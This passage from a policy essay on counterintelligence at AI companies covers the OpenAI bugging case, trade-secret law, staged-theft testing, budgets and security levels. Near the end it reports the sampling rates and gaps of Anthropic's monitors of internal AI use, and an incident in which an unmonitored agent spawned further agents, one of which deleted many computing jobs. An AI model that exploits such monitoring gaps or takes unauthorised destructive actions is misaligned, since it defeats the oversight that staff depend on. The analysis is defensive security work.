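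The new camera produced much better evidence, because few people would have a reason to look behind that television. The chatbot records may be even stronger evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint alleges that prompts on 27 and 28 September, before staff had found the recorder, mentioned its unique network address. This connects the device to the account, but prosecutors still have to prove who typed the prompts. They haven't charged Alfozan's wife.

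Alfozan could still enter the building on 5 October, so OpenAI either hadn't identified him yet or had decided to wait. The delay produced the video. But security staff then removed the recording board from his bag, and he could have noticed it was missing as soon as he collected the bag. He wrote to the company reporting several items stolen, including cash and headphones, but not the board. His flight was six days away. Removing the board was reasonable, since he might have used it to bug another room, but from then on OpenAI and the FBI had little to gain by waiting.

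The case also shows why an estimate of the loss should go back further than the first evidence. OpenAI could not recover any files from its copy of the device's memory card. It said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but this doesn't cover conversations. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). If that is right, an estimate based only on the hidden device would have covered about two days of meetings and missed most of the month.

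### The Saudi contacts, the charge and the defence

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the royal wanted him to join a Saudi AI project, and he replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares vested. A note on his "Riyadh tasks" included finding a flat and a job for his wife.

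He was due to go on parental leave when he took the flight. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official paid for his family's tickets after the arrest, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that the Saudi consulate offered to help pay his bail. All of this could fit either a spy preparing to escape or a new father planning to move home for a better job.

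Alfozan faces one charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. His first lawyer said the allegations seemed "wholly out of character", and a later defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

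Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October as a flight risk, then approved his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse thought the interception charge alone didn't justify keeping him in jail, and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer in OpenAI case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His guilt remains undecided, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

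### How investigations go wrong

Questioning a suspect too early can easily tip him off. Google questioned Linwei Ding before finding most of his uploads, and he made another copy afterwards. Larkfield would interview the suspect last, with two people present, after it had secured its records and asked the FBI whether to wait. The lawyer would explain that their client was the company, not the employee. Nobody would lock the door, since holding someone against their will could be a crime.

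Investigators can also spoil evidence by opening original files, which may change their timestamps, or by searching in a way that a court won't accept. A company can usually search its own premises without a warrant, but if the FBI directs the search, a judge may treat it as a government search, which often requires one. The company and the FBI should therefore agree in advance who will open a bag or install a camera. The camera shouldn't record sound, because secretly recording other people's conversations could be illegal.

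The worst mistake is to accuse an innocent person. In January 2011 the French carmaker Renault suspended and then dismissed three managers whom it suspected of selling secrets about electric cars. The evidence came from a security officer's informant, who claimed that the men had foreign bank accounts. Renault's leaders didn't know who the informant was. French investigators found no such accounts, and police arrested the security officer on suspicion of fraud. Renault apologised in March. It had suspended the men before filing a criminal complaint, when nobody with the power to check the accounts had yet done so.

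The FBI made a similar mistake while looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. It suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, and sent a man posing as a Russian to his home to offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit the next day, as an honest officer should, but investigators took his calm as a sign that he was a very skilled spy. The CIA suspended him for well over a year. Before running such a test, investigators should write down which result would count in the suspect's favour, because a test with no such result can't clear anybody.

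### What the government adds and what companies fear

The government may learn of a spy at a company before the company does, perhaps by intercepting a message. It can share classified details only with people who have a clearance, so Larkfield should have at least two in case one is away or under suspicion. The warning may still be vague, because the government wants to protect its source. If the government says only that the spy is on the training team, Larkfield has reason to check the logs but not to dismiss anyone.

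The FBI can also get a court's permission for searches a company can't make. OpenAI could inspect its own cameras and logs but had no right to search an employee's personal computer, where prosecutors say they found the recordings. In the case of Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of following Palantir's employees, Durns reports that the FBI recovered $18,000 in cash, two laptops and two iPhones, among other items. Palantir's staff could have described his car, but only the authorities could find out who was sending him instructions. The authorities can also stop a suspect from boarding a plane.

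Companies have several reasons to hesitate before reporting a suspected spy to the FBI. An arrest makes news, and customers may ask what the spy took. A publicly traded company may have to inform investors while the investigation is still secret. The FBI may want to watch the suspect for months when the company would rather remove him. The company also can't close a case once the FBI has opened it.

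Companies also fear that a trial will expose the secret they wanted to protect. A defendant is entitled to see much of the evidence and may call experts to argue that the technique was already public. Federal law requires judges to protect trade secrets in these cases, and an owner can object under seal before a judge orders disclosure. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different charge. To convict Alfozan of interception, they need to prove that he secretly recorded people or tried to, but not that anyone discussed a valuable secret.

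A company can discuss these concerns with the FBI before handing over technical details. It should establish the contact before it needs help, so that it doesn't lose time looking for the right agent after someone finds a hidden microphone.

### The law on stolen secrets

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two main crimes. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave companies a federal right to sue.

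| Route | What prosecutors or the company must prove | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic espionage | The person knowingly stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | Up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Theft of trade secrets | The person knowingly stole one for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | Up to 10 years in prison |
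| Civil suit | Someone wrongly acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret | Court orders and damages |

Espionage is harder to prove than theft because a spy may hide who he works for, or may not know. A court overturned Ding's espionage convictions for this reason, but not his theft convictions.

In a civil suit, Larkfield would need to show only that its claim was more likely true than not, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt. It could ask a judge to stop a rival from using the method and, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of stolen material without warning the other side. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount. But the rival would still know the method, and a court can't bar an engineer from a new job merely because of what the engineer knows. A civil suit is most useful against a competitor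 that sells its products in the United States, and is rarely practical against a foreign intelligence service.

Under both acts, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The law doesn't list which measures qualify, but Larkfield could show a court its access lists, confidentiality agreements, file labels and records of removing people from compartments. These records are therefore useful even if the compartment fails to stop the thief. A company that left a training method in a chat channel open to 3,000 employees would have a weaker case, though it might still succeed if they had all promised confidentiality.

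A company also has to respect the whistleblower protections in the 2016 act. If a confidentiality agreement doesn't mention the employee's right to report suspected crimes to a lawyer or the government, the company can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that employee.

### How much help is available

The government has given companies mixed signals. FBI director Kash Patel, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice release, calls protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Yet the government has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments ran together, and the FBI's counterintelligence squads are reportedly short of staff. Nearly a quarter of all FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. The figures don't show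 how many of those agents came from counterintelligence, and the number may have changed since.

The FBI responded quickly to OpenAI, and the arrest came nine days after the recorder was discovered. But OpenAI is one of the world's best-known companies, and its suspect had a flight booked. A labelling firm with 20 employees and an odd entry in its logs shouldn't expect the same speed. Larkfield would therefore help its small suppliers preserve evidence while they waited for the FBI.

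The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, is also working with AI companies against foreign spying, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency can tell companies how foreign services operate and which systems they are attacking, but the FBI is responsible for investigating an employee in San Francisco. An earlier report claimed that the NSA had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, and the NSA didn't say whether it had. A company should keep separate records of the security advice it receives and any requests to change its research, so that its board can judge each on its merits.

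### Should the law require counterintelligence?

The United States already requires some companies to have a counterintelligence programme. Contractors cleared to handle classified information must appoint a senior official for insider threats, train their staff and report suspicious contacts. These rules don't apply to an AI company without classified work, even if its secrets are more valuable than a contractor's.

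Some writers want the government to do more. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of the leading AI companies should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) wants Congress to investigate whether other important companies are, like Nvidia, at risk of espionage and unaware of it, and to push companies and the executive branch to improve their defences.

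One argument for mandatory standards is competition. A company whose security measures slow its research may fall behind a competitor without them, whereas a common rule would slow both. A company may also neglect risks to the public, since a stolen model could help someone attack a hospital that never did business with its developer.

*The name is Spy, Corporate Spy* (Klement, 2026) summarises a study by Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli of American businesses that spies had successfully targeted. On average, these businesses lost about 40% of their revenue within five years, but they barely changed their hiring or their work with foreign partners. Spies may choose companies that are about to lose ground anyway, so theft may not explain the whole decline. Klement suggests that most businesses either don't care or don't know how much espionage harms them. The government could help by sharing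 what it knows if businesses are unaware of the harm, but information alone won't be enough if they know and still do nothing.

Opponents can point out that a company losing 40% of its revenue already has a strong reason to protect itself. They can also argue that detailed rules go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy an assessor instead of stopping a spy, as critics say happened with Microsoft's government cloud. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a new competitor. Managers might respond to a vague duty by avoiding foreign-born researchers. A government office that collected every company's security plans would be a tempting target. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by American intelligence agencies.

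The best first step would be a narrow law covering companies with the most capable models and suppliers with access to those models' weights. It could require them to name a responsible executive, keep access logs for two years and confidentially tell the FBI when they have good evidence of foreign involvement. These duties would help investigators while letting each company decide how to divide its research.

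A reporting rule could lead companies to stop looking for spies so that they had nothing to report. Congress could reduce that temptation by barring regulators from basing fines on prompt reports, while still penalising companies that hid thefts they knew about.

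## Testing the programme and setting its budget

A year without catching a spy is weak evidence that a company has none. Suppose Larkfield employs three spies and has a 40% chance of catching each one in a year. The chance that it catches none is 0.6³, or 22%. The number of spies caught is also a poor measure, because the company may have missed many others. Larkfield therefore has to stage thefts and see whether it detects them. It should also measure routine work that makes real thefts harder, such as removing old permissions.

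### Staging a theft

In a realistic exercise, a volunteer from a research team plays an employee recruited by a competitor and tries to get a document labelled ALPINE out of the company. The document is formatted like a real one but contains no real research. Only the organiser, the general counsel and one independent director know about the exercise. It ends when the document leaves the company, time runs out, or investigators are about to question the volunteer or call the FBI.

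The volunteer carries a letter of authority from someone entitled to give it. In September 2019 police arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside an Iowa courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security, but the county owned the building and the sheriff didn't accept that the state could authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later. A company that rents its offices should get the landlord's consent before the test.

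Afterwards, the organiser compares the volunteer's diary with the security team's records. Suppose Larkfield stages 20 thefts. Its logs record 19 of them, its software raises an alert for 18, and its analysts recognise 16 as thefts. Larkfield would then gain most from helping its analysts, who dismissed two of the 18 alerts.

### What 16 out of 20 means

Larkfield detected 16 of the 20 staged thefts, or 80%, but so small a sample leaves the true detection rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, Larkfield would detect 16 or more of 20 thefts only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 94%, Larkfield would detect 16 or fewer equally rarely. Detecting 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%, but would take five times as many exercises.

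Small samples also make it hard to see whether the programme is improving. Even if Larkfield's defences stayed the same, luck alone would make the number of thefts detected out of 20 differ by four or more between two years about one time in five. A drop from 16 to 12 the next year would therefore not show that the defences had got worse.

The interval doesn't allow for differences between testers and spies, and testers are probably easier to catch. Testers have a few weeks to finish, whereas a spy can copy one page a month for years, so some exercises should last six months or more. A spy can also memorise a recipe and write it down at home, which no monitoring software will detect. If Larkfield adds five such thefts to its results as failures, its detection rate falls from 80% (16 out of 20) to 64% (16 out of 25).

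The rate applies only to the systems that Larkfield tested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes how unevenly Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI. One monitor checks 25% of the important actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. At 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious requests. Anthropic designed these monitors mainly to catch misbehaving AI, but a spy working through an agent would benefit from the same gaps.

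In one incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. A spy's agent that only copied files would not have left such an obvious sign, so exercises should include unmonitored accounts and machines.

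### Other measures, and how to game them

No single figure is enough, because people change their behaviour to improve whatever their managers count.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it | A check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged thefts | Whether the whole programme works | Warn the analysts, or choose easy thefts | An outsider chooses the dates and methods |
| Planted test files | Whether software blocks each way out | Tune the software to recognise the test file | Use new files each time |
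| Time from first sign to response | How long a spy could keep working | Start the clock at the alert | Start it at the first trace in the logs |
| Share of stale access rights | How many people have access they don't need | Mark every permission as still needed | Check a random sample against actual use |
| False accusations | Harm to honest staff | Leave cases open, or never accuse anyone | Count everyone questioned or suspended and not charged or dismissed within six months |
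| Staff reports | Whether people recognise and report approaches | Encourage trivial reports | Send test approaches and count how many staff report |
| Delay to research | What security costs the company | Stop the clock while a request is "incomplete" | Ask researchers how long they waited |

Even the people running a test can spoil it. In April 2006 an official at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens US airline passengers, emailed airport security staff to warn them about covert tests and described one of the testers. The agency denied trying to cheat. Larkfield should keep its exercises secret from anyone whose bonus depends on the result.

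Planted files test software rather than people, so a company can send one through every blocked route each week. Such tests would have helped Anthropic, whose filters against biological weapons misuse didn't run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged, so the logs showed no sign of a problem. A weekly test message that the filters should have blocked would have exposed the fault within days.

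A response time measured from the start of a breach can be much longer than one measured from its discovery. In April 2026 contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. Google questioned Linwei Ding six days after noticing an upload and 18 months after his first one. A company should report both times, since the time from discovery measures how fast its staff work and the time from the start of the breach measures how long a thief had to act.

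The number of staff reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many approaches staff received. Larkfield could hire a firm to send 50 employees a plausible offer of paid consulting. If 15 report it, the estimated reporting rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 45%. The company should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests, and shouldn't punish or name anyone who replies to the offer.

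Stale access is easier to count. In Larkfield's first inventory, 210 people could read about the training method and only 60 worked on it, so 71% of those permissions were stale. Larkfield should report this figure separately for its most valuable compartments, because a manager could lower the overall percentage by removing 1,000 permissions to old holiday calendars while leaving five unnecessary administrators in place.

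Measurements of delay need a similar check. If researchers give up asking for information, the number of requests falls and the compartment seems to cause less delay. Research managers may also exaggerate delays to get rid of a rule they dislike. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff widely about how security affects their work. Such a survey could reveal both problems if the answers are anonymous.

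### A plan for 3,000 people

Larkfield first takes cheap measures and addresses the routes that even an amateur could use. It starts keeping logs immediately so that it can begin behaviour analytics later in the year.

| Stage | What Larkfield does |
| --- | --- |
| First three months | Lists its secrets and cuts the training method's access list from 210 to 60; copies logs to a separate system and keeps them for two years; blocks uploads to outside storage; has new staff collect laptops in person; establishes contact with the FBI and an outside law firm; stages five thefts |
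| Rest of the first year | Puts its five most valuable secrets in enforced compartments of 60 people each; interviews everyone in them; starts behaviour analytics; plants decoys; renegotiates supplier contracts; stages 15 more thefts |
| Years two to four | Repeats the interviews and exercises; closes compartments whose secrets are out of date; plans a secure building, stronger vetting and hardware checks; decides whether to move the most valuable compartment to ISL4 |

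The last stage takes longest because Larkfield can't buy some protections quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to prepare secure buildings, personnel vetting and supplier checks. The isolated buildings required at ISL5 can take years because they need specialised construction, official accreditation and perhaps government help.

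Larkfield can start all three without committing itself to ISL4. It can find a site and hire an architect, write the vetting rules and look for a government sponsor for clearances, and ask suppliers where their hardware and software components come from. If the design costs $1.5 million, the vetting plan $500,000 and the supplier work $1 million, preparation costs $3 million.

RAND suggests mandatory holidays and rotating duties at ISL4, because irregularities can surface when someone else takes over the work. This measure is cheap enough to try sooner. For example, a spy who has to approve his own odd transfers every week would struggle to keep them hidden during a two-week absence.

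### What the first year costs

Ma puts most counterintelligence salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, so Larkfield uses the midpoint of $350,000. It values other employees' time at $250 an hour. The remaining figures are assumptions that a real company should replace with its own.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterintelligence staff | 14 × $350,000, plus 30% for taxes, benefits and equipment | $6.37 million |
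| Borrowed engineers | 20 people × 12 weeks × 40 hours × $250 | $2.40 million |
| Monitoring software and log storage | 3,000 people × $600 | $1.80 million |
| Laptop collection | 200 remote hires × $1,500 | $0.30 million |
| Night cover for urgent supplier requests | Fixed sum | $0.25 million |
| Outside testers, auditors and lawyers | Fixed sum | $1.00 million |
| Training and reporting | 3,000 people × 4 hours × $250 | $3.00 million |
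| Requests for information from compartments | 5 compartments × 40 hours × 48 weeks × $250 | $2.40 million |
| Total | | $17.52 million |

The 14 staff are a head of the programme, four analysts, two investigators, three engineers for the access systems, and four people for vetting and staff support. Vetting needs so many because Larkfield has to interview 300 people in the compartments and 40 administrators. At 20 hours each, the interviews take 6,800 hours, or the work of about three and a half people. If everyone earned $200,000, the total would fall to $14.8 million, and at $500,000 it would rise to $20.3 million.

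Larkfield may struggle to recruit all 14 quickly. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma, says demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. Borrowing engineers fills part of the gap. Anthropic did this on a larger scale in April 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It also paused most new product features and moved some researchers off model training. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. At Larkfield's hourly rate, 150 engineers for ten weeks would cost $15 million, not counting the delayed features.

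Slower work inside the compartments may be the largest cost, and Larkfield can't measure it. If compartments slow their 300 members by 5%, beyond the time spent on requests, the company loses another 28,800 hours, worth $7.2 million. The total would then be almost $25 million.

Larkfield can compare that with what it would lose in a theft. If losing the training method would cost it $300 million, a $17.5 million programme pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss by about 6 percentage points a year. With the 5% slowdown, it would need to reduce the chance by about 8 points. The programme also protects other secrets, which lowers the threshold, but Larkfield's loss may be smaller than the $300 million the thief gains, which would raise it.

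### How outsiders can check

Customers, investors and governments have to decide whether to believe a company's claims about its security. But if the company described its defences in full, a spy would learn which routes to avoid. Several measures partly solve this problem.

An accredited auditor can inspect the access lists, test the controls and publish an opinion. The company usually pays the auditor and may choose which systems to include, as happened with the assessment of Microsoft's government cloud. It would be better if a regulator or insurer chose the auditor, and the auditor published the scope and the number of tests. Larkfield's auditor might report that the company detected 16 of 20 staged thefts in five compartments, without revealing how the other four succeeded.

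An embedded assessor works inside the company for months with much the same access as an employee, and can see how people behave when no audit is due. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But an assessor is another insider whom a spy service could recruit, so Larkfield should vet assessors like its own staff and admit them to one compartment at a time. Their contracts should let them publish unfavourable conclusions.

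A company can also publish a report with the sensitive parts removed. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) explains that METR and an internal stress-testing team received the removed text and commented on whether removing it was appropriate. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement of the removals rather than Anthropic's alone. The company could release a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day of publication. A regulator who later obtained the full text could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it since.

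Finally, a company can publish a security target with a date, such as reaching RAND's fourth security level for its weights by the end of 2028. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies set public milestones and report regularly on their progress. A company can later change its target, so the target commits it only if outsiders keep the old versions. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from the threats it covers.

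### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it named controls such as limits on outgoing data, two-person authorisation and restrictions on the software staff can run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on weights, including hardware security keys and hourly identity checks for people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic says it removed caveats about six of the ten but doesn't identify which six, so readers can't tell whether the rule requiring two people to approve access to weights has exceptions. Anthropic also says its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

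OpenAI has described its tents and separate repositories only in general terms, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds less public detail about OpenAI's progress towards RAND's fourth security level.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third level for protecting model weights (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither fully meets that level. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

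Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because outsiders can miss controls that a company keeps secret, though they can also miss exceptions to the controls it has announced. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown software flaws.

A single level can also hide uneven progress. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is a level-four measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, while level four requires the limits to be in hardware.

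These assessments concern weights, and much less is public about the security of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build each insight level on the weight level with the same number, so a company below the third weight level can't have reached ISL3. A company that has reached the third weight level would still need compartments, staff monitoring and the other ISL3 measures for its insights. No AI company has published how many staged thefts it detects, how many stale permissions it finds or how many innocent employees it investigates, so outsiders can't tell how well any company's programme works.

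Companies may disclose more if governments require it. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, but adds that transparency alone isn't enough. Its own commitment to outside review is weaker. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, notes that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of these reports.

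### Stop near ISL3 or prepare for more?

Companies that stop near ISL3 assume that their likely attackers are criminals, industrial spies and insiders acting alone. They can defend this choice by pointing to the expense and disruption of ISL4. ISL3 is close to what defence contractors and other regulated businesses already do, whereas ISL4 requires soundproofed rooms, strict travel rules and limits on remote work, and some researchers would leave rather than accept them. Many methods also lose their value before a company could finish a secure building. Larkfield's training method has a useful life of 18 months, so a building that takes three years could protect only the methods that replace it.

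Preparing for ISL4 makes sense if a leading state is willing to mount a standard operation against the company, as Larkfield expects. The incentive to steal weights may also grow. Anthropic argues that stricter customer checks and defences against copying block easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

Whether ISL4 is worth its cost depends heavily on how interested a state is in the company's methods, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Larkfield moves only its 60-person training compartment to ISL4. A shielded building with 20 square metres per person at $10,000 per square metre costs $12 million, or $2.4 million a year over five years. If the new rules slow the 60 people by 20%, Larkfield loses another $5.8 million a year, which brings the total to about $8.2 million a year. If the chance of a state stealing a $300 million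 method is 1% a year, the expected loss is $3 million a year, so even perfect protection isn't worth the cost. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $30 million a year, and ISL4 breaks even if it prevents just over a quarter of the thefts.

ISL5 assumes that a leading state has made the company one of its few top priorities. RAND's measures at this level include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. They allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. Larkfield's secrets don't seem valuable enough to justify these measures for commercial reasons. A government might still consider them justified if a stolen model could help someone build weapons, but it should then help pay for them.

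Larkfield should reach ISL3 and test it before building anything more elaborate, because a state can use an exposed password as easily as a criminal can. It should still spend the $3 million on preparation in years two and three, so that it has a site, a design and a list of suppliers ready if it decides to build ISL4. The board should agree in advance what would make it go ahead, such as an FBI warning that a state has targeted its researchers, or a new method worth several times as much as the current one.
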